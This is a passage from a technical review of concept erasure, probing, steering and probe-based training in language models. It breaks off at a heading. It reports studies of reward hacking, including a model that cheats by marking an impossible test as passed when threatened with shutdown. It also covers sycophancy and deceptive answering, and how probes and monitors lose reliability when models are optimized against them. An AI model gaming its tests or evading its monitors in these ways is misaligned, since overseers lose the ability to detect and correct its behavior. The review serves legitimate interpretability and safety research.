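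LEACE minimizes the overall change to the activations, regardless of which information matters for a task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the requirement that the activations' covariance with a task label stay the same. Its method, SPLINCE (originally SPLICE), makes the smallest edit that removes the concept linearly and preserves that covariance. This requires the concept and the task to have different directions.

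Suppose that in the two-dimensional example, activations for reviews by professional critics differ from those for other reviews by (2, 1) on average. LEACE changes this difference to (0.9, 1). SPLINCE keeps it at (2, 1) by turning every activation (h₁, h₂) into (2h₂, h₂), but it changes the activations more, with an average squared change of 2.4 compared with 1.19 for LEACE.

LEACE, SPLINCE and projecting out D work equally well if one then retrains a linear classifier without regularization. All three preserve only h₂, so the new classifier can compensate for their different scales and make the same predictions. Holsteg and colleagues prove this for any two projections that map the same directions to zero. The choice of edit matters with regularization, or when the layers after the edit stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model.

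They edited the last layer of three fixed Llama models and tested them on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has two scores, one for how strongly stereotypes associate it with men and one for how strongly the word's meaning does (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The edit was meant to remove the effect of the stereotype and preserve the effect of the meaning. The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no effect.

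| Model | Score | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Meaning | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama-2-13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Meaning | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE retained more of the effect of meaning than LEACE in all three models. But the models' behavior still changed even though SPLINCE preserved the covariance exactly. The effect of meaning rose by more than half in the Llama-2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama-3-8B. Holsteg and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

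SPLINCE also faces the conflict between overall and within-group protection. It guards the concept overall and preserves the linear task signal, so, as He and colleagues point out, it must leave some linear leakage within groups whenever the concept and task labels are correlated.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to separate the concept from the task before erasing the concept. They measure how much harder the task becomes to predict when LEACE removes the concept, then train a transformation of the representation that reduces this interference. Applying existing erasers after this transformation raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of task and concept by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage of the concept.

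### Removing source and language from document embeddings

Linear removal is most useful when no later layers process the result. For example, search engines and clustering programs often compare documents by the dot product of their embeddings. If the documents come from several sources or languages, the source or language can affect the dot product more than the content does.

In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), Fan, Sachan and colleagues used LEACE to remove source or language from the embeddings of ten models. In one test, they searched for the Italian summary of a Swiss court decision using the German one, or the reverse. With the largest multilingual model, the correct summary was the top result for 17.5% of searches before removal and 82.6% after. Removal also made clusters of newspaper articles and congressional bills match the documents' topics better in all ten models.

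The conditions were favorable for LEACE because the researchers fitted it to the same documents they then searched, so the guarantee applied exactly. Language was also a dominant feature of the embeddings. In one model, the first principal component separated German from French almost perfectly. Across datasets, search improved more when the first component accounted for more of the variance (correlation 0.79).

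Fan and colleagues checked for side effects by applying erasers fitted on two of their datasets to unrelated search and similarity benchmarks, and average performance didn't fall. But the method needs a label for every document in the fitting data, and it didn't help with English news from dozens of sources, many of which contributed only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing language information with LEACE gave mixed results for multilingual search, possibly because short queries differ from the documents they are meant to find.

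## What removal does to the model's behavior

The model may still act on a concept after an edit makes one layer's activations linearly guarded. Conversely, an edit that leaves the concept detectable by probes may still change the output by damaging something else. A removal experiment therefore needs to measure both how well newly trained probes predict the concept after the edit and how the output changes.

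### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, deleting that property should hurt its performance. To test this on BERT, they used INLP to remove six grammatical properties from the last layer, just before BERT predicts a word. In the first experiment, the word is visible in the input, so BERT mostly has to reproduce it. Its accuracy before any edit is 94%.

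Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions, to check whether accuracy dropped only because the edit deleted a lot of information. The table gives accuracies in percent. A dependency label names a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Same number of random directions |
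| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from a model's representations and measured how much word prediction got worse. Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes detect them well. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered word prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction was about −0.09, and they concluded that probe accuracy doesn't indicate how important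 a property is for the task.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The drops rank the properties in the same order as the number of directions removed, so they partly reflect how much INLP deleted. If we measure the damage relative to the random control, the rank correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.58. With only six properties, either value could be chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they show directly that a property can be easy to read at a layer even when the model doesn't need it there.

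In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching the correct label to each edited activation, then retrained the output layer. If the edit had removed only the property, this should restore accuracy. Accuracy recovered almost completely for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%. In that case, INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, along with much other information.

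The researchers also repeated the experiment with the word hidden, which is how BERT mostly trains. Accuracy was 57.0% before the edit, 33.3% after removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags, and 54.6% after removing random directions instead. It fell mainly on function words. For determiners such as "the", it dropped from 82.3% to 16.6%, but for nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, the edited model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such errors if the model had lost information about which kind of word belongs in the gap, and they are more convincing evidence of that loss than the drop in accuracy alone.

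### The same test with a more precise eraser

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six tests. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. They then replaced INLP with two other methods, LEACE and projection along differences between class means. The table shows word prediction accuracy in percent, which started at 94.1%.

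| Property | INLP | Random, matched to INLP | LEACE | Random, matched to LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

LEACE and INLP both reduced probe accuracy to about chance, but removing dependency labels lowered the model's performance by only 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP. Most of the damage from INLP therefore came from losing other information. Some of the difference may also come from nonlinear traces of the property, which LEACE leaves in place and INLP largely destroys. Projection along the class means lowered performance somewhat more than LEACE did, but the overall pattern was the same.

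Removing any of the three properties now hurts performance more than removing random directions does, which is better evidence that BERT uses them. But the random control is also a weaker test than before. Twelve random directions out of 768 contain on average under 2% of an activation's squared length, whereas directions between class means tend to contain more. Removing any 12 directions with large variance might lower performance by a point or two.

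### Why a probe removes more than the concept

A drop in performance might also mean that the probe had learned task features and the edit deleted them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even under conditions that should favor a good probe. In their setting, the concept and the task have separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates predict its label perfectly, so the task coordinates are unnecessary for the probe.

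Kumar and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, gives weight to the task coordinates whenever these also separate the concept's classes among those examples. Logistic regression without regularization approaches this classifier if it trains long enough on classes that a linear boundary can separate. Using the task coordinates moves the boundary further from the nearest examples, which lowers the loss even though accuracy is already perfect.

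Take four people whose activations have a gender coordinate and a profession coordinate, in that order.

| Gender | Profession | Original activation | After projecting out the probe | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| + | − | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| − | − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| − | + | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |

The first coordinate alone separates the genders, with the nearest person 1 unit from the boundary. The direction (0.71, 0.71) also separates them, with the nearest person 1.41 units from the boundary. The maximum-margin probe for gender therefore weights profession as heavily as gender, although the two labels are uncorrelated among these four people.

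Projecting out that probe damages a profession classifier that uses only the second coordinate. Its input becomes 0 for two of the four people, so it can't classify them. For the other two, the second coordinate after the edit is the gender coordinate with its sign reversed, so the classifier now depends on gender, which it previously ignored.

Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and that removing each new direction shrinks the activations further, so enough rounds can delete everything.

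### Testing removal on models that ignore the concept

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept. The concept couldn't help these classifiers predict the labels, so a good removal method should not change their behavior. The four datasets each paired a task with a concept: detecting contradiction between two sentences (negation words), detecting whether a tweet mentions another user (the author's gender), classifying tweet sentiment (the author's race), and detecting number words in synthetic texts (sentence length).

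INLP eventually reduced the frozen classifier to guessing on the synthetic texts, whatever the correlation between concept and task. On the sentence pairs, it did so at every level of correlation except zero. On both sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude from these drops that the classifiers relied on the concept, though they had been trained not to. The label-restoration control might reveal the error, since restoring gender labels wouldn't replace lost information about the task.

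Stopping early isn't a safe remedy. When the task and concept labels of the synthetic texts agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it did before removal began.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training against a second classifier that predicts the concept. They prove that this classifier can predict the concept equally well from a network that uses it and one that doesn't, and that the network using it can have a larger margin on the task. They measured reliance on the concept by accuracy on examples where the usual correlation is reversed. Adversarial training reduced this reliance for the sentence pairs but left a substantial amount, and it made no significant difference for the tweets. When they started from a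 classifier that ignored negation, adversarial training made it use negation.

### What carries over to closed-form erasure

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways. LEACE contains a probe, but it subtracts along the mean difference. In the four-person example, the mean difference for gender is (4, 0), which has no profession component, so LEACE leaves the profession coordinate unchanged. It also takes only one step, so it can't gradually delete everything.

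Correlated labels remain a problem. When gender and profession are correlated, the mean difference for gender includes some of the profession signal. Holsteg and colleagues measured this by removing gender from a model that identifies professors from their biographies. As they made the two labels more correlated, LEACE removed a significant part of the profession signal, and SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE on test data without the correlation. Fitting the eraser on a more balanced dataset would reduce this problem, if the researcher knows which labels to balance.

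The arguments about margins and repeated projections apply to INLP and to projecting out a trained probe, but not to LEACE or to projecting out the mean difference. The argument about correlated data applies to all four methods, as does the recommended check that removal shouldn't change a model that doesn't use the concept.

### When the concept comes back

Behavior can survive a successful removal because later layers rebuild what the edit deleted. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal at later layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, the model recovered much less from early removal, and after an edit at the second layer, later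 probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. Presumably, the model can recompute a word's part of speech when the word is visible, but not when the part of speech has to be inferred from context.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used AION-1, a transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies, to estimate redshift, a proxy for distance. The estimates depend on how spread out a galaxy's light is, because replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the share of variance explained (R²) from 0.931 to 0.556.

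Zhang and colleagues applied LEACE to this property after the first of the model's twelve blocks, and a linear probe's R² fell from 0.903 to 0. Right after the next attention module, R² had returned to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. They had measured the erasure on the average over all tokens, so the attention module may have recovered the property from differences between individual tokens.

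The rebuilt copy was only a partial substitute. At the end of the network, a probe for redshift had an R² of 0.865, down from 0.918. That drop was about five times as large as the one after a control edit fitted to shuffled labels. A researcher who checked only the restored probe would have concluded that the edit did nothing.

### Redundant copies and counterweights

The information may also already exist in several places. In the same block of AION-1, a probe could read how extended a galaxy is better from one attention head than from any other, with an R² of 0.767. Yet setting that head's output to zero changed the R² for redshift by less than 0.002, even among the most extended galaxies. A probe on the other eleven heads read galaxy extent just as well (0.771). *The Objective Decides* (2026), which studies networks that predict physical motion, makes the same point about interchange interventions.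 Overwriting one direction leaves parallel copies intact, so the measured effect is only a lower bound on how much the network uses the quantity.

One response is to remove more directions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests this on Ouro, a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing a single concept direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, while removing ten directions left only 6 intact. According to the paper, the next pass can restore what a narrow removal deletes, but not what a wide one deletes. But the ten directions were those that best reconstruct the whole activation, so removing them probably deleted much more than the concept. Wider removal helps rule out redundancy as the reason behavior doesn't change, but it also makes any change more likely to come from collateral damage.

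Researchers call it self-repair when later components seem to compensate for a deleted one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent compensation isn't a reaction to the deletion. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of that amount. Together they add 3. Deleting the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4, and the first neuron looks less important than it is. This looks like self-repair, even though the later neuron still subtracts a quarter of whatever the first one adds, which is now zero.

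Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The researchers gradually varied those neurons' signal from its normal value, through zero, to its value for the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of 81 later directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly in a straight line, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. A component that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend.

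They chose these directions because the weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general. They also edited individual neurons, not probe directions. But if the same thing happens when someone projects out a concept, the change in output will understate how much the model used it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) makes this more plausible by reporting that later layers often correct earlier ones even when nothing has been deleted.

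Removing a direction can also fail to change the model's behavior because the model never used that direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Projecting out probe directions had about as much effect as projecting out random ones, while replacing the networks' whole internal state had a much larger effect. The relevant information was therefore in the state, but the networks may have made some use of the probe directions that redundant copies of the information hid.

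### When other behavior changes too

Removing one concept also removes part of any other concept whose direction overlaps with it. If the two directions have a cosine of ρ, projecting out one leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. Klein's directions for service and food in restaurant reviews had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so projecting out service would leave 58% to 31% of the food direction's squared length.

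Holsteg and colleagues also tried SAL in their experiment on professions and pronouns. For a binary concept, SAL is the same as projecting out the mean difference. In Llama-3-8B, a word's gendered meaning originally changed the odds of "he" over "she" by a factor of 19. That factor fell to 7.7 after LEACE and to 3.5 after SAL. Both methods reduced the effect of stereotypes by about the same amount, so a test of stereotypes alone would have missed the extra damage from SAL.

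Removal can bias the model's answers. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the 16 features that ranked high for both the truth probe and the model's answer, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model had been told to answer deceptively, and its accuracy of 40% didn't improve. The deleted features had favored "True", so deleting them pushed answers toward "False" regardless of the facts. Removal also did damage in Liu's experiment on medical questions, where projecting out the "overthinking" direction lowered accuracy instead of correcting errors.

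### Steering can work where removal fails

Steering tests whether adding activity along a direction is enough to change a behavior, while projecting the direction out tests whether the behavior depends on the activity already there. An independent researcher has proposed requiring the second test, called a necessity check, before relying on a safety probe's direction to control a behavior, and tried it on refusal and sycophancy in several language models. Projecting out a direction that detected and steered a behavior didn't always reduce that behavior. For sycophancy in Llama-3, projecting out the mean difference worked, but projecting out the direction of a logistic regression probe had no clear effect.

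Geometry can explain why steering along a probe direction works when projecting it out has little effect. Suppose the model responds only to the mean difference, and the probe direction has a cosine of 0.25 with it. Adding 4 units along the probe direction moves the activation 1 unit along the mean difference, which may be enough to change the model's behavior. But projecting out the probe direction leaves 97% of the mean difference's length. A larger steering step can make up for a poor direction, while projection has no step size to increase.

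Some behaviors seem to depend on a single direction. For example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in language models depends on one mean-difference direction.

Another independent researcher compared how steering and removal affect cheating. In the main scenario, Gemma-2-2B plays a coding assistant that will be shut down if it fails an impossible test once more, and it can cheat by setting a variable that marks the test as passed. It cheated in 26% of responses. Steering with vectors for calm and confidence raised this to 44%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 4%. In a second scenario, where the model could copy answers from a file, steering in either direction with the same vectors reduced cheating, so the effect depended heavily on the situation.

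The researcher also trained a probe to predict cheating from the activations of the responses, and suppressed the probe's direction at every token while the model wrote new responses. Two language models judged the results in three settings. One found no change in the average cheating rate. The other found a 9-point drop, almost entirely because of a 30-point drop in one setting. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, the change in a single setting is uncertain by 20 to 25 points. The judges also disagreed about what counts as cheating. In one setting, one judge put the rate before suppression at 80% and the other put it at 33%.

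Steering the opposite way had cut cheating to 4% in the main scenario, so an edit along a fixed vector can reduce it. The researcher concluded that adding a direction can control cheating while suppressing a probe's direction can't, but the two directions also differed. The steering vectors came from stories about emotions and acted at layer 17, while the probe direction came from the model's responses and acted at layer 20. Projecting out the steering vectors would have separated the effect of the direction from the effect of the operation, but the experiment didn't include that test. Without it, the simplest reading is that the probe found a sign of cheating that the model doesn't need in order to cheat.

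## What happens when a probe's score is optimized

A probe's score is a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether a review is positive. Steering along the probe's weights raises the score directly, and some researchers also train models to get better scores. Both practices are subject to Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

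### How a score and its concept come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. One, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with its own goals. The other three require only a probe and someone trying to raise its score.

Regressional Goodhart affects anyone who selects for high scores. Suppose a probe's score equals a review's true positivity plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. Reviews that score 4 then have an average positivity of only 2, because on average half of the score is error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. With normally distributed errors, selecting for higher scores still raises average positivity, but by less than it raises the score. *On Goodhart's law* shows that this depends on how common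 large errors are. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal (here, positivity), the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a measure outside the range where anyone has checked its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's range. A linear probe is at risk because its score has no upper limit. With the weights w = (1, −0.9) from the two-dimensional movie review example, adding 10w to an activation raises the score by 18.1. That is nine times the gap between average positive and negative reviews, and it is unclear what a review nine times as positive would be.

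Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Its simplest form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a case that is harder to notice, in which a model trained to rate answers may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. A sentiment probe that has partly learned to detect comedies could fail in the same way.

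### Why a probe can't certify its own edit

Steering along a probe's weights is a form of metric manipulation. Adding a vector v to an activation raises the score by w·v. Among vectors of a given length, this product is largest when v points along w, so w is the direction that raises the score fastest. The smallest edit that raises the score by an amount Δ is therefore

(Δ / ‖w‖²) w

In the movie review example, the mean difference is D = (2, 0) and the average scores of the two classes differ by 2. Since ‖w‖² = 1.81, the smallest edit that closes this gap is about (1.1, −1.0).

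| Edit | Length | Rise in score | Change in the first coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along w: (1.1, −1.0) | 1.49 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Along D: (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both edits give an average negative review the score of an average positive one. On average, the classes differ only in the first coordinate, but the edit along w moves it by just 55% of that difference. The rest of the rise in score comes from the second coordinate, the intensity of the wording.

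Looking for unusual activations wouldn't reveal the problem, because the edit moves the average negative review to about (0.1, −1.0), where one would expect a mildly worded positive review. The edit will work as well as its score suggests if the later layers also read sentiment along w, but it will have about half the intended effect if they read only the first coordinate. The score is the same in both cases because it is calculated from the edited activation, before any later layer processes it.

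Using the probe to evaluate such an edit is therefore circular. The same is true of an edit along the mean difference D, because w·D is the gap between the two classes' average scores for any w. It is also true of removal. Projecting out w sets every score to zero, but in this example a new probe trained on the edited activations still has an AUROC of 0.75.

A second probe is useful only if its results can differ from the first probe's. In the example, using the mean difference as a probe reveals the shortfall, because its score rises by only 55% of its own gap. Another logistic regression trained on the same reviews would probably have similar weights and fail to reveal it.

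### Turning the score into a training signal

Steering leaves the model's weights alone. Researchers can also change the weights so that the model scores lower for an unwanted concept without any edit at run time. One option is to add the score to the loss that training minimizes:

loss = task loss + λ · score

The training algorithm then calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights to lower it. The other option is to subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning:

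reward = task reward − λ · score

When the probe's score is used as a reward, the algorithm samples responses and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. It doesn't calculate how the activations produced the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient of this reward with the gradient when the score is used as a loss. If the probe is applied to the model being trained, the loss gradient contains the same term as the reward gradient, plus a second term that changes the score of a fixed response.

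Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain what subtracting the score does. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model then gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the flattering one's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, training makes the flattering answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the plain one. If a flattery probe also scores the flattering answer higher by 1, subtracting λ times the probe's score from the reward cancels this advantage when λ = 1. When λ = 2, the plain answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the flattering one. If the probe also responds to politeness, polite answers lose reward too.

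To test this, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting a score for the trait during preference training substantially reduced how often the model showed it, though the reduction varied by trait.

Papadatos and Freedman had used a probe this way two years earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). Their probe read the activations of a reward model, a separate network that rates responses during training, and they lowered the reward when the probe found signs of sycophancy. Optimizing this corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. This is an easier setting than training a model against a probe on its own activations, because optimizing the responses doesn't change the network that the probe reads.

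### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) studied the harder setting, in which probe scores are the only signal for how the model should behave. Libon and colleagues tried to make two models less harmful: a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal direction had been removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation. They also tried to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest.

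At each training step, the model wrote responses to a mix of prompts, and the probe gave every token a score z, with positive values for harmful or dishonest text. Each token then contributed

max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5, and one with a score of −1 or less adds nothing. A second term penalized changes in the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, to protect its other abilities. Training lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

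Libon and colleagues compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe keeps its original weights. A continuously updated probe trains a little more after every step, on the changed model's activations for the same labeled texts. A retrained probe starts from scratch each time. The researchers also compared a single linear probe with sets of probes that flag a token if any of them fires, including a set of 16 that use nonlinear features.

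With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much a response helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 with every type of frozen probe. Continuously updating the probes reduced harmful responses substantially, and retraining them had a similar effect.

For most of the later tests, the researchers used the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its original average score on three benchmarks, which covered knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. With continuously updated probes, these versions explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they changed the subject, gave answers with no usable content, or produced disrupted text, which was especially common in Mistral. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas,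 which it called a "bomb dish". The training loss penalizes harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. Some of the drop in harmfulness therefore comes from the models becoming less coherent on harmful prompts, which the benchmarks don't measure.

The honesty results don't have this problem, because the responses stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise in the prompt. The test measured how often the model avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressured it to lie. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear set and 0.75 with a set of linear probes, without a loss of general ability. The test had only 100 prompts, so the differences between types of probe could easily be chance. The researchers also used the same honesty score to choose the best version of each model, which inflates the gains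 somewhat.

A probe's accuracy poorly predicted how useful it was in training. Before training, the single linear probe and the set of nonlinear probes detected harmfulness about equally well, but training against the nonlinear set reduced harmfulness more.

Libon and colleagues also compared this training with steering along a mean-difference vector. With the same labeled examples, training Mistral gave a better trade-off between harmlessness and general ability than steering it did, at every dataset size. Their training method also beat direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, except at 5,000 pairs, where the two were comparable.

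### Whether the concept stays decodable

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to see whether the concept was still decodable. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. Only the updated probes have a result for honesty.

| Concept and model | Trained against | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmfulness, Mistral | Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
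| | Nonlinear set | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Harmfulness, Llama | Linear probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Nonlinear set | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Honesty, Qwen | Linear probe | 0.99 | | 0.98 | |
| | Nonlinear set | 0.99 | | 0.99 | |

The concepts remained about as decodable as before, whether the probes were frozen or refit during training, so refitting can't be what preserved them. Refitting did change the model's behavior.

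The direction that detected harmfulness changed during training. The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from where they started. Anyone with a probe or steering vector from before such training should recompute it afterward.

The AUROCs in the table come from responses in existing datasets, not from responses the trained models wrote. They show that the models' activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch a trained model's own harmful responses. The honesty result also depends on the dataset. On the prompts that measured the gain in honesty, a new probe fitted to other data had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after.

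In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the task. When Fel and colleagues used the probe's score as a loss in their reward-hacking experiments, the original probe became much less accurate, even when the loss suppressed the hacking. A new linear probe could detect the hacking again. Across all their experiments, new linear probes recovered the concept in most settings, and the original probe remained largely reliable when they used the score only as a reward.

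They also returned to Libon and colleagues' harmfulness setting, where they scored each response by running it through a frozen copy of the starting model and projecting the activations onto a mean difference. Using this score as a reward, without refitting, led to less harmfulness than continuously updated probes did at the same level of general ability. Refitting may therefore matter mainly when the probe reads activations that training is changing.

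### Toxicity and hallucination

Smaller experiments on toxicity fit this pattern. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. In a comparison run, a text-only classifier picked the replies instead. Before training, the model gave toxic replies 23% of the time.

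| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC of the probes used in training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, toxicity became harder to decode when training didn't use a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferring replies by their probe scores trains the model to keep the features the probe uses. But they ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, too few to distinguish 11% from 15%. The comparison also favors the text classifier, because the same classifier measured toxicity at the end.

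They also added the probe score to the loss while training the model to imitate toxic comments. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% after ordinary training without the score. The original probes stayed accurate, with an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958 after training with the score and 0.974 after ordinary training, but adding the score barely changed the model's behavior either.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as rewards to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flags claims that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another set of probes grades its retraction or correction. These grades are the main part of the reward, which is also multiplied by ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic. The researchers produced the grades by running the text through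 a frozen copy of the starting model, as Fel and colleagues later did.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, mostly because it inserted corrections while the model was writing. On its own, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims. Inserting corrections made the rest of the text more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. With the same flagging and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations.

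The side effects were small. Nine of ten benchmark scores changed by at most one point, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The model still made about 63 factual claims per response, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less.

Corrections selected with the reward probes were equally successful whether the probes were applied to the trained model or the frozen copy. Selecting from more of the untrained model's corrections also kept improving the results, up to 256 candidates. If the probes' errors had largely determined which candidates ranked highest, the results should have leveled off or worsened.

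The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search both provided the labels for the probes and judged the final results. It would therefore miss any mistake the probes had learned from those labels. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to check for such mistakes. They also warn that further optimization might make the probes less reliable.

Rewards from probes don't always work this well. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda found that plain probe penalties mostly failed to stop Qwen3-4B from cheating on coding problems, though better-designed penalties reduced similar behavior on other tasks. Accuracy before training was again a poor guide to results. Artificial monitors that made random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as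 real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

### The dispute over training on probes

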